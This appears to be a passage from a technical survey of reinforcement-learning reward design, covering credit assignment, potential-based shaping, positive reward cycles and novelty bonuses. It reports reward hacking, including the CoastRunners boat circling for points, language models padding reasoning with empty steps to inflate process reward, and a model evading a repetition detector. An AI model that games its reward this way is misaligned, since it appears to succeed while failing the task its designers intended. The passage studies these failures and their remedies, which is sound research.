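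The best policies stay the same because the rewards in each episode still add up to the original total. An extra reward at the end corrects for any error in the network's predictions. The proof covers undiscounted tasks that end. With discounting, moving a reward earlier makes it worth more. At γ = 0.5, moving the goal's reward of 10 to the first step would raise its value from 0.02 to 10 and make the corridor better than the loop. Even without discounting, bad predictions can create spurious rewards that slow learning. RUDDER's advantage was much smaller on Atari, where it got higher final scores than a standard algorithm in 29 of 52 games.

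Later methods split up the return in other ways. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cuts each episode in two at a random point and trains a network to score the pieces so that the scores add up to the episode's reward. The score of the first t+1 steps minus the score of the first t gives a reward for the latest step, and a second network learns to predict that reward from the state and action alone.

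Their condition for preserving the best policy is that the new action values differ from the true ones only by an amount that depends on the state:

Q̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) + δ(s)

Adding the same amount to every action in a state leaves their ranking unchanged. The learned rewards meet this condition only approximately, and the argument assumes that the episode's reward is a sum of hidden rewards for individual steps.

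Lin and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated robot tasks, withholding all reward until the end of episodes of up to 1,000 steps. It beat RUDDER on all seven. On most of the tasks, it also beat a much cruder method that gives every step in an episode the same credit, but the cruder method did slightly better at making a humanoid stand up.

### Late observations and late actions

A delayed reward is different from a delay in what the agent sees or does. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (Liotet, 2023) shows that the longer an agent waits to observe the state, or for its actions to take effect, the lower the best return it can achieve. To act well, the agent has to track the last state it saw and every action it has chosen since. With two possible actions and a ten-step delay, there are 1,024 possible action sequences for each state.

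Liotet also distinguishes two meanings of "delayed reward". The designer may give one reward at the end because scoring each step is too hard, as in chess. Or each step may have its own reward that arrives late, as when a person rates an action some time later. A late reward usually slows learning without lowering final performance, but the agent may have to work out which step it belongs to.

### One score for a whole answer

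Language-model training usually gives every token in a response the same credit. GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, every token in the correct ones gets +1.73 and every token in the wrong ones gets −0.58. The final score therefore reaches the first token immediately, as it does with full returns.

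The drawback is also the same as with full returns. Training reinforces every step in a correct answer, including any false starts or pointless checks, and discourages every step in a wrong answer, even if nine out of ten were good. These errors mostly cancel out over many samples, because a phrase that doesn't affect the score gets about as much positive credit as negative. But a training run has a limited number of samples, and if a harmless habit becomes common by chance, the score provides no training signal against it.

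In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) considers equal credit crude but workable for shorter responses. It works less well when a model acts as an agent, taking turns with an environment by searching the web or running code. Reasoning responses range from about 500 tokens to more than 30,000, while agents often take 10 to 100 turns or more and use hundreds of thousands of tokens. One wrong tool call on turn 3 can then cause dozens of correct later actions to receive the same penalty.

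### Credit for each turn

Many researchers have therefore tried to give each turn its own credit. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, do this for agents that answer questions by searching. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model measures how predictable the correct answer has become. If d is the remaining gap, roughly the negative average log-probability of the answer's tokens, a call's basic credit is

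δ = log(d before / d after)

Reducing the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 earns a credit of 0.69, while reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns 0.02. Each credit is a temporal-difference error with γ = 1 and no immediate reward. The credits' total depends only on the first and last gaps, so an agent can't collect more by making useless searches. In practice, Tao and colleagues also give each call some credit for progress over the next few calls, because a search may only find a link that the agent opens later. With this extra credit, the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

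TRACE raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark, from 7.2 to 35.6, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 8.4 to 42.6. The lower scores are from the same models before TRACE training, so the gains combine the effect of turn-level credit with that of reinforcement learning in general.

*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares different kinds of credit more directly. One test uses Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with either sparse or more frequent rewards. The table gives success rates in per cent for a model with 3 billion parameters. PPO and Turn-PPO both use a learned value function, which PPO applies at each token and Turn-PPO at each turn.

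| Method | What gets its own credit | Sparse reward | Frequent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The whole attempt | 28.7 | 60.9 |
| GiGPO | The whole attempt, plus actions compared with others taken from the same state | 63.8 | 47.7 |
| PPO | Each token | 35.4 | 29.2 |
| Turn-PPO | Each turn | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| VETTA | Each turn, adjusted for each token | 84.9 | 80.7 |

More frequent rewards doubled GRPO's success rate but made almost no difference to Turn-PPO's, apparently because Turn-PPO's value function already gave useful feedback at each turn. The other three methods did worse with more frequent rewards.

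On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 77.6% of the time with GRPO, 90.2% with GiGPO, 94.3% with Turn-PPO and 95.5% with VETTA. The last two results are too close to rank, because the reported variation comes from sampling a trained model several times rather than from repeating the training.

How turn and token credit are combined also matters. In a shopping task, Chen and colleagues found that adding them gave 55.0% success, worse than using either alone. When they first subtracted the average token credit within each turn, so that token credit only shifted credit between that turn's tokens, success rose to 72.8%.

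Training can raise an agent's success rate without improving each step. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) put a 4-billion-parameter model in the same situations before and after GRPO training and scored its next action. The trained model did better in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a grid puzzle. Over the coding run, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

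The trained model was better at recovering from mistakes. After the researchers inserted a mistake, it chose the better action in about two-thirds of cases and solved 51.3% of FrozenLake puzzles, compared with 38.6% before training. Its advantage appeared late in an attempt and shrank or disappeared when the model had few turns.

Poor credit assignment is one possible explanation, but a reward for eventual success also gives a model little incentive to avoid mistakes it has time to fix, just as the maze robot had no incentive to hurry. The step scores in FrozenLake used a γ of 0.95, so they penalised delays that the training reward did not.

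Zhu and colleagues found some support for both explanations. Turn-level credit from GiGPO and exact step values each made results on FrozenLake steadier under tight turn limits. On BFCL, a tool-use benchmark without exact step scores, GiGPO did about as well as GRPO. Varying the turn limit during training, which makes slow recoveries fail more often, improved performance across turn limits and reduced the decline in step quality, so the objective seems to have been at least part of the problem.

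## Rewards that can be collected again and again

In the corridor example, an agent with γ = 0.99 never reaches the goal because it keeps repeating a loop. The loop is a positive cycle, a sequence of actions that returns the agent to its starting state with a net gain in reward. It gives the same reward on every lap, unlike a novelty bonus, which fades, or food, which is worth little until hunger returns.

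### Two agents that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

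OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) describes the best-known later case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average the agent scored 20% more than human players.

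OpenAI reports that circling in the lagoon scored higher than any normal run of the course could, so the agent had learned the behaviour that the reward favoured. Neither case is evidence that an agent represented points or reward as its aim.

### Paying for progress without paying for loops

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general remedy in 1999. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, Klassen (2016) explains it with a simplified bicycle problem. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and rewards are not discounted. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it collects the most reward by repeating this forever instead of reaching the goal.

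The designer can fix this by also subtracting 3 for each step back. A step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back now gives -4. Going forward and back gives a total of -2, the same as before the designer changed the rewards.

In general, the designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each step's reward the discounted change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

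This is potential-based shaping. Over n steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. If the agent runs forever with γ below 1, the remaining term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, the designer sets the potential of the end state to 0. Either way, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen notes that the argument covers all policies, so near-optimal ones stay near-optimal too.

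With no discounting, the converse also holds. *ViStep-RL* (2026), a study of agents that work from images, considers rewards F(x, y) for moving from progress score x to progress score y. It proves that if such a reward sums to zero on every closed loop, it must be a difference of potentials. The proof defines h(x) as F(0, x). The rewards for going from 0 to x and back must sum to zero, so F(x, 0) = −h(x). The rewards on the loop from 0 to x to y and back to 0 must also sum to zero, so h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0, which gives F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x).

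In the corridor, suppose the designer wants to encourage the agent to explore the loop without making it stay there. The designer removes the reward of 1 per lap and gives the three positions along the loop potentials of 1, 2 and 3, with Φ = 0 at the start and everywhere in the corridor. With γ = 0.9, a lap then looks like this:

| Step of the lap | Φ before | Φ after | Reward | Value at the start of the lap |
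|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.720 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.567 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | −3.0 | −2.187 |

The last column adds up to 0 because the agent loses on the fourth step everything it gained on the first three. Going straight to the goal is now the best policy for every γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, the agent loses nothing by doing a few laps first, because the reward includes no penalty for taking longer.

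The designer has to replace the lap reward. Adding potential-based shaping to it would not help, because such shaping provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and at γ = 0.99 that policy is to circle.

### Where the guarantee fails

The proof depends on details that a designer can easily get wrong, such as the potential at the end of an episode. Suppose the third position on the loop had a potential of 12, γ was 1, and a time limit ended the episode there. The agent would keep the 12, which is more than the goal's 10. To prevent this, the designer has to subtract any remaining potential whenever an episode ends, including when time runs out.

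The shaping formula must also use the agent's own γ. If the designer leaves γ out and gives a reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the steps of a lap earn +1, +1, +1 and −3. For an agent with γ = 0.5, the lap is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.375 = 1.375, while the goal is worth only 0.02. The lap's rewards sum to zero without discounting, but the −3 comes last, so the agent discounts it most.

The potentials must also stay fixed. If a state's potential changes over time, the agent can gain by arriving when it is high and leaving when it is low. At γ = 1, Klassen's version of the theorem also assumes that every policy eventually ends the episode. If an agent could circle forever in the repaired corridor, its running total would repeat 1, 2, 3, 0 and never converge, so it could not be compared with another policy's total.

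Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem covers only which behavior is optimal, not how an agent learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that a learner such as Q-learning makes the same updates with shaping as it would without shaping if its initial value estimates were all higher by Φ(s). The two learners also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state, as nearly all common methods do.

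A good potential can save a lot of time. The one-step learner in the corridor needed about 400 choices before it preferred the goal. If the potentials equal the true values of the original problem at γ = 0.9, both routes start with an estimate of 3.87. With a learning rate of 0.5, a single step onto the loop lowers the loop's estimate to 3.57, while a step into the corridor leaves the corridor's estimate unchanged. The agent therefore prefers the corridor almost immediately. This is an idealized case, because a designer who knew the true values would have little need to train the agent.

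A bad potential would leave the best policy unchanged, but the agent might never learn it. Wiewiora points out that if the initial estimates are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal.

### Human trainers and positive circuits

People who train agents by hand often create positive cycles without meaning to. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call these "positive circuits" and trace them to a habit of giving more praise than criticism. They examined data from 46 people who had taught agents to play Tetris or to drive a car up a hill. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave mostly positive reward even though their agents could not clear ten lines a game.

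A cycle of repeatable rewards can easily be worth more to an agent than a goal that is rewarded only once. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a cycle that earns an average of 0.5 per step, repeated indefinitely, is worth about 50.

Knox and Stone first tested this with the hill task, where a car must rock back and forth between two slopes to reach the top of one. They used 19 models of human reward, each learned from one trainer's feedback, to train new agents with 15 values of γ. Training lasted 4,000 episodes of up to 400 steps. At γ = 1, the agents ended with the worst possible performance under all 19 models, and at γ = 0.99 under 18 of them. Many of the agents at γ = 1 did well at first and then quickly got worse. Knox and Stone watched five of them, and all five were circling. With every model, the agent at γ = 1 collected more reward per episode than the one at γ = 0, so the agents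 that failed the hill task were succeeding at collecting reward.

The 19 trainers had taught agents with γ = 0, however, and might have given different feedback to far-sighted ones. Knox and Stone therefore ran a live experiment in which online workers taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each worker trained an agent with one of five values of γ, pressing one key to give a reward of +1 and another to give −1. The agent learned a model of its trainer's rewards and replanned about 40 times per move, so its behavior was always close to optimal for the rewards it had learned. Differences between the groups therefore came mainly from the agents' different objectives rather than from slow learning.

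The session ended after the robot found the water five times or took 300 steps. Success fell as γ rose, and significantly fewer agents found the water all five times at γ = 0.9 or γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Of the 42 trainers in the analysis, 35 created at least one positive cycle, including half of those who gave mostly negative reward. Within each group, the agents that never found the water received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than all the others. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group said that the robot responded only to the punishment key.

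A low γ avoids the problem because the agent gives little weight to later laps. But at γ = 0 the trainer has to teach the right move in every square, since the agent cannot work back from a reward at the goal.

Knox and Stone's other remedy was to make the task continuing. When the robot reached the water, it went back to the start and carried on, and later rewards still counted towards its earlier actions. Reaching the water no longer stopped the robot from collecting further reward, just as in a corridor where the goal sends the agent back to the start.

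Knox and Stone repeated the experiment this way, with between 20 and 23 trainers per group after exclusions. Agents now did about equally well at every γ below 1, and the γ = 0.99 group had the highest rate of full success. The far-sighted agents also coped better with changes. When Knox and Stone blocked the best route for agents that had found the water five times, 9 of 19 at γ = 0.99 still found it, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. When they started the agents from each of ten squares off the usual route, 18 of the 19 at γ = 0.99 found the water every time.

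This resembles the test in which researchers move a rat's water, and it suggests that the agents had learned something about where the goal was as well as which moves their trainers liked. But the agents had a built-in planner, so the result does not show that training alone would give an agent a goal. The agents at γ = 0.99 may also have had more experience with the unusual squares.

Making the task continuing worked less well with a more typical learning algorithm. Most algorithms update nearby states more often than distant ones, because they learn from where the agent has been or might soon go. Knox and Stone built such an agent and trained it at γ = 0.99 in the continuing maze. It took a median of 250 steps to first find the water, compared with 70 for the original planner. They attribute this to all values starting at 0 while most human reward is positive, so the agent assigns higher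 values to places it has already learned about than to places it hasn't. The agent keeps returning to familiar squares even though a better plan exists, and the trainer never gets a chance to reward it near the water.

### Experts who score one step at a time

Experts make this mistake too. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, to write rewards for a simple grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. It should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. Each participant chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

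Most participants (83%) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and assigned rewards in that order. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. Under these rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking seems sensible. Drinking earns 0.3 at every step, while an agent that goes for food risks becoming thirsty on the way and facing a long walk back at −1 per step.

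Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each participant's final reward and compared it with the best policy for the real task. In 53% of cases, the reward failed for at least some placements of food and water. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite corners, where fetching food takes longer and standing still is relatively more rewarding.

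Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them warned against any positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent would stay at the water to collect it. That participant's own reward function gave 0.5 for that condition, and it failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

All the available algorithms could learn the task from a reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, but 97% of participants added extra reward to guide the agent.

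### Lingering, ending early and time limits

A positive reward at every step can keep an agent from finishing even without a loop. Suppose an agent can end its episode now for a reward of G, or stay where it is and collect c per step. Staying forever is worth c/(1−γ), so the agent should stay whenever c is greater than (1−γ)G. With G = 10 and γ = 0.99, the agent should stay if c is above 0.1.

A penalty at every step instead gives the agent an incentive to end the episode early. Suppose the designer of the corridor subtracts 2 at each step to make the agent hurry, and a pit one step from the start also ends the episode. With γ = 1, walking the ten steps to the goal returns 10 − 20 = −10, while stepping into the pit returns −2. The pit gives the higher return for any penalty above about 1.11 per step.

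These effects depend on episodes ending. If a task never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1−γ) to the return of every policy, which does not change which policies are best. If it can end, a positive constant favours policies with long episodes and a negative one favours policies with short ones. This is why mostly positive feedback did so much less harm in Knox and Stone's continuing maze.

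Knox and Stone considered making all rewards negative, which removes every positive cycle. But this is safe only if every way of ending the episode is a success. To test a task where one ending is a failure, they added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water. At γ = 0.99, the planner again did much better when the task was continuing. In the episodic version, the learner that favoured nearby states was more likely than the planner to reach the water ten times. Knox and Stone suspect that it was worse at finding the positive cycles, which would mean that a weaker learner can do better at the real task when the reward is wrong.

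A time limit stops an agent from collecting reward forever, but it often leaves the loop attractive. In the original corridor with γ = 1 and a limit of 100 steps, an agent that can see how much time is left should run 22 laps, which take 88 steps, and then walk 10 steps to the goal. This earns a total reward of 32, compared with 25 for circling the whole time and 10 for going straight to the goal.

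An agent that can't observe the time remaining can't tell its 22nd lap from its first, so it does best to circle for all 100 steps and never reach the goal. The agent in Booth and colleagues' grid world couldn't observe the time remaining either. The 400-step limit in Knox and Stone's hill task kept the returns finite, but the cars still circled until time ran out.

Going straight to the goal is the best choice only if the time limit is 10 to 13 steps. With 14, the agent has time for one lap first, and with 9 or fewer it can't reach the goal at all. Time limits also weaken per-step penalties, because the penalties stop when time runs out, whether or not the agent has finished. If the exit of a maze is too far away to reach in the remaining steps, an agent that loses 1 point per step does no worse by standing still than by moving.

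Training code can also cancel the effect of a time limit. Some algorithms treat a timeout as an interruption and add the estimated value of the last state to the return. The agent then learns to act as if the task would continue.

### Repeated steps in language-model reasoning

The same problem arises when language models are trained with rewards for each step of their reasoning. A process reward model scores the individual steps of a written solution. It can give feedback long before the final answer, but if training adds up the scores, a solution can get a higher total reward just by having more steps.

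Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model they trained on maths problems. They rewarded it for correct final answers and added the scores from a process reward model. The model learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, and eventually each was just a single word or an emoji. The useless steps in one example scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but the solution had so many steps that its return was 146.

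The reward model gave positive scores to padding and repeats, so each one added to the return, much like another lap. This isn't strictly a positive cycle, because the text gets longer with every step, so the model never returns to an earlier state.

Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero, so extra steps can never add reward. *Delta* sets the reward to the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, when the model always picks its most likely next token.

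| Reward used in training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.9 |
| Correct answers only | 30.6 |
| Correct answers and step scores | 11.2 |
| The same, with Clip | 30.3 |
| The same, with Delta | 30.7 |
| The same, with both | 31.4 |

The 11.2% figure is from the end of the first of five passes through the training data, chosen because the model got much worse later. Both remedies prevented the collapse, but even together they added less than 1 percentage point to the model's result with rewards for correct answers only.

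Delta resembles potential-based shaping with the sign reversed. Each step earns its own score minus the next step's, except near the end. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 followed by a final step, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0. The returns from the first three steps onward are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so each step's return from the process reward is its own score. In effect, Delta uses γ = 0 for the step scores and γ = 1 for the final answer. This is close to Knox and Stone's low-γ remedy, although Gao and colleagues present Delta as a way to keep the total reward bounded.

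In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) also attribute the problem to adding up scores. Their method, PURE, sets the return to the lowest score among the remaining steps and gives no process reward to steps after the worst one. Repeating a good step then gains nothing, because it cannot raise the minimum.

Cheng and colleagues compared summing the scores with taking the minimum on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five maths benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and the best version reached 49.3%. When they also rewarded correct final answers on a tenth of the problems, the model reached 53.3%.

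The model trained with summed scores learned to plan and never solve anything, rather than simply repeating itself. The process reward model gave high scores to steps that planned a solution and low scores to steps that got the solution wrong, so planning raised the total without the risk of a low score.

Adding steps can lower the minimum but never raise it, which encourages the model to write fewer. From training step 270, the version trained without any correct-answer rewards started producing empty responses or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model, which gave these responses high scores and scores each step without information about whether anything follows.

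A model can also become repetitive without being rewarded for each repeat, so repetition alone doesn't show that the reward can be collected again and again. In another run with the minimum, Cheng and colleagues trained a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, and doubled the weight of the process reward. At step 361, some long and highly repetitive responses got the right answer and received full credit. Training collapsed within five updates. Withholding the reward from responses that a repetition detector flagged did not help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

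A similar failure occurred in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which trained a model to write critiques of other models' responses and rewarded it for matching critiques by people. Late in training, the model began to write the same critique over and over. Its process reward rose while its reward for correct judgements fell. In response, the researchers instructed the model used to compare critiques to check for repeated arguments first.

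In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent earned process reward for good habits such as inspecting the footage. It learned to keep calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped without committing to a result. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 fixed this. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, about the same as the 0.559 it averaged when trained without process reward, but it kept some of the good habits.

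*ViStep-RL* explains how a reward can produce this kind of lingering. If an agent is rewarded at every step for its current level of progress, it can complete everything except the answer and then wait, collecting nearly the full reward at each step. Rewarding only changes in progress removes this incentive.

*SWE-MILE* (2026) gives agents that write software a process reward of Φ(after) − Φ(before), where the potential Φ rises when the agent finds relevant files or repairs failing tests and falls when it breaks something. The undiscounted total is the final potential minus the initial one, so an agent gains nothing by breaking a test and then repairing it. The designers don't subtract the final potential at the end, so this reward can still change which policy is best. It gives partial credit for unfinished work, which may well be what they want.

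When the agent has to write a whole repository, *SWE-MILE* also caps each step's gain at 3 and its loss at 6, before weighting. This keeps one large change from dominating, but the rewards no longer cancel when the agent returns to an earlier state. In theory, an agent could gain 10 by repairing ten tests one at a time, then lose only 6 by breaking them all in a single step, for a net gain of 4 before weighting each time it repeated the cycle.

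## Novelty bonuses: rewards that fade with familiarity

A far-sighted agent in the corridor example never leaves the loop because every lap earns the same reward. A novelty bonus is an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states, and it shrinks as those states become familiar. Designers add one when the task's own rewards are so rare that an agent acting at random would hardly ever find them. The agent trains on the task reward plus the bonus, but designers judge it on the task reward alone.

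Novelty bonuses can cause compulsive repetition even though they are meant to fade, because some bonuses don't fade and some agents keep pursuing a bonus after it is gone.

### Counts, prediction errors and random networks

The simplest bonus depends on N(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s:

β / √N(s)

Here β scales the bonus. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) also describes a stricter version that gives 1 for the first visit and nothing afterwards.

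A count bonus fades only if the agent revisits the same states. A robot's camera almost never records the same image twice, so nearly every image would count as new. Researchers therefore use pseudo-counts, which treat similar states as repeats.

A second kind of bonus rewards surprise. The agent learns a model f that predicts the next state s′ from the current state and action, and the bonus is proportional to the model's error:

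(η/2) · ‖f(s, a) − s′‖

The factor η scales the bonus, which fades as the model improves. But Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the bonus may never fade where outcomes are random. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 at random. A model that always predicts 0.5 has an error of 0.5 every time, so with η = 1 the bonus stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches.

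This is the noisy television problem. An agent in front of a screen full of static always fails to predict something, so the bonus becomes an ordinary repeatable reward. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.25 at every step is worth 25, while the goal in the corridor is worth only 9.14 from the start, so an agent with such a screen beside it should never leave.

One remedy is to reward learning instead of error. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about how the environment works. The information gain from a step is the resulting fall in uncertainty about θ:

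IG = H(θ before the step) − H(θ after the step)

H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Once the agent is confident that the screen shows 0 and 1 equally often, it learns almost nothing from looking again. Caron and colleagues prove that such bonuses converge to zero as the agent becomes certain about the environment. But large neural networks can only approximate information gain, so in practice the bonuses may fade less reliably.

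Random network distillation avoids predicting the future altogether. It uses a network g with random weights that never change, and trains a second network ĝ to reproduce g's output on the observations x that the agent encounters. The bonus is the remaining error:

‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖²

The error is small for familiar observations and usually large for unfamiliar ones. Because g always gives the same output for the same input, the second network can learn that output even when the agent cannot predict what comes next. A screen that alternates randomly between two pictures therefore soon stops earning a bonus, but one that keeps showing new pictures can still keep the agent watching. In *Never Give Up*, Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) suspect that even the on-screen timer in the video game Pitfall! made familiar rooms look new.

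### A fading loop in the corridor

Suppose that the nth lap of an episode now gives a reward of 1/√n instead of 1, and that the agent can see how many laps it has run. Another lap delays the goal by four steps, so it is worthwhile only if its discounted reward exceeds the cost of that delay:

γ³/√n > 10γ⁹(1 − γ⁴)

At γ = 0.99, a lap is worth running only if its reward is more than 0.371. The seventh lap gives 0.378 and the eighth 0.354, so the best agent runs seven laps and then goes to the goal. Its return is 10.45, compared with 9.14 for going straight to the goal.

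| γ | Best number of laps before the goal |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 7 |
| 0.999 | 634 |
| 1 | No limit |

With a fading bonus, the agent therefore eventually stops repeating the loop for any γ below 1, but it still takes a long time to stop when γ is very close to 1. At γ = 1, delay does not reduce the value of later rewards, so even a tiny bonus makes another lap worthwhile.

The best agent also runs the seven laps in every episode, because the count restarts each time. If the count carried over, the best agent would run seven laps in the first episode and go straight to the goal in all later ones. Researchers call a bonus episodic if its count restarts each episode and lifelong if the count carries over.

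### Why learners handle fading badly

These calculations describe optimal behaviour. A learner has to work from estimates, and its estimates can lag behind the bonus.

Suppose the agent cannot see the lap count. It keeps an estimate of the reward for a lap, which starts at 1 after the first lap and moves a tenth of the way towards each new reward. The estimate doesn't fall below 0.371 until the agent finishes its 21st lap, which earns only 0.22. The agent then stops, having run three times as many laps as it should, so this is a temporary kind of compulsive repetition.

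The bonus can also run out too soon. In a maze with two long tunnels, an agent might explore the first half of the left tunnel until its bonus is nearly gone, then happen to turn right and spend the next few hundred episodes in the other tunnel. The unexplored half of the left tunnel would still earn a full bonus, but the agent has never been there, so its value estimates don't reflect that. The familiar half no longer earns enough to bring it back. Researchers call this failure to return to the edge of explored territory detachment. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues note that designers who rely on a vanishing bonus have to carefully match how fast it fades to how fast the agent learns.

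The third problem is that count bonuses violate an assumption of most learning algorithms, that the same action in the same state always has the same expected reward. With a count bonus, the reward also depends on past visits, which the agent usually can't observe. Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out that the best policy may then require memory. The seven-lap policy does, for example, because an agent that sees only its position can't tell the seventh lap from the eighth.

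### Bonuses that come back every episode

Never Give Up, the agent that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built, combines episodic and lifelong novelty. It stores a compressed description of every observation in the current episode and empties this memory when the episode ends. The episodic bonus is roughly 1/√n, where n measures how many similar observations are already in memory. A lifelong factor α, based on the distillation error, then multiplies it:

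bonus = episodic bonus × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The factor can raise the bonus for states that are new over the agent's whole lifetime, but it never falls below 1. This addresses detachment because each new episode rewards the agent again for passing through familiar states, and from there it may reach new ones.

To keep noisy televisions from distracting the agent, the network that compresses observations is trained to predict which action took the agent from one observation to the next. Random scenery doesn't help with this prediction, so the network tends to ignore it. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested this in mazes whose walls changed colour at random on every step. Every episode had a new maze, and the bonus was the only reward. The agent learned to follow each branch as far as possible before turning back. Agents with an untrained compression network, or with random network distillation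 alone, learned to avoid hitting the walls, which ended the episode, but did not learn to explore. They could get new observations just by moving back and forth between two squares.

A bonus that returns every episode never stops distorting the agent's behaviour. Never Give Up therefore learns 32 policies in one network, each with a different weight on the bonus, from 0 to 0.3. The exploratory policies find rewards, while the zero-weight policy tries only to maximise the game score. The discount factor also varies, from 0.997 for the zero-weight policy to 0.99 for the most exploratory one, which has less need to look far ahead because it gets a bonus at every step.

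The table shows average scores on three Atari games. The full agent's scores come from its zero-weight policy.

| Agent | Pitfall! | Montezuma's Revenge | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | −3.5 | 2,300 | 20.9 |
| One policy, episodic bonus only | 15,200 | 3,000 | −8.1 |
| One policy, episodic and lifelong | 9,400 | 8,700 | −9.4 |
| 32 policies, episodic and lifelong | 8,400 | 10,400 | 19.6 |

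In Pong, where rewards are frequent, the bonus severely hurt the performance of an agent with a single policy, and using separate policies recovered nearly all of the loss. The lifelong factor helped a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge but apparently not in Pitfall!, though the Pitfall! scores varied widely between runs. Sharing one network among the policies also hurt performance. In Beam Rider, another game with frequent rewards, the full agent scored 68,700, compared with 111,100 for the agent without a bonus.

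### Showing the agent its own history

Creus Castanyer and colleagues use a single policy and add the visit counts, or whatever else determines the bonus, to the agent's description of its state. With this method, called SOFE, the reward depends only on things the agent can observe, so the reward function no longer changes during training. However, the agent has many more states to learn about.

One test of SOFE used a maze where reaching the goal takes 75 coordinated actions. Agents without a bonus never got any reward. Three learning algorithms came close to the best possible result, but only when the agent could see the counts. One of the three had a memory and could in principle have learned to count for itself, yet it still did better with SOFE.

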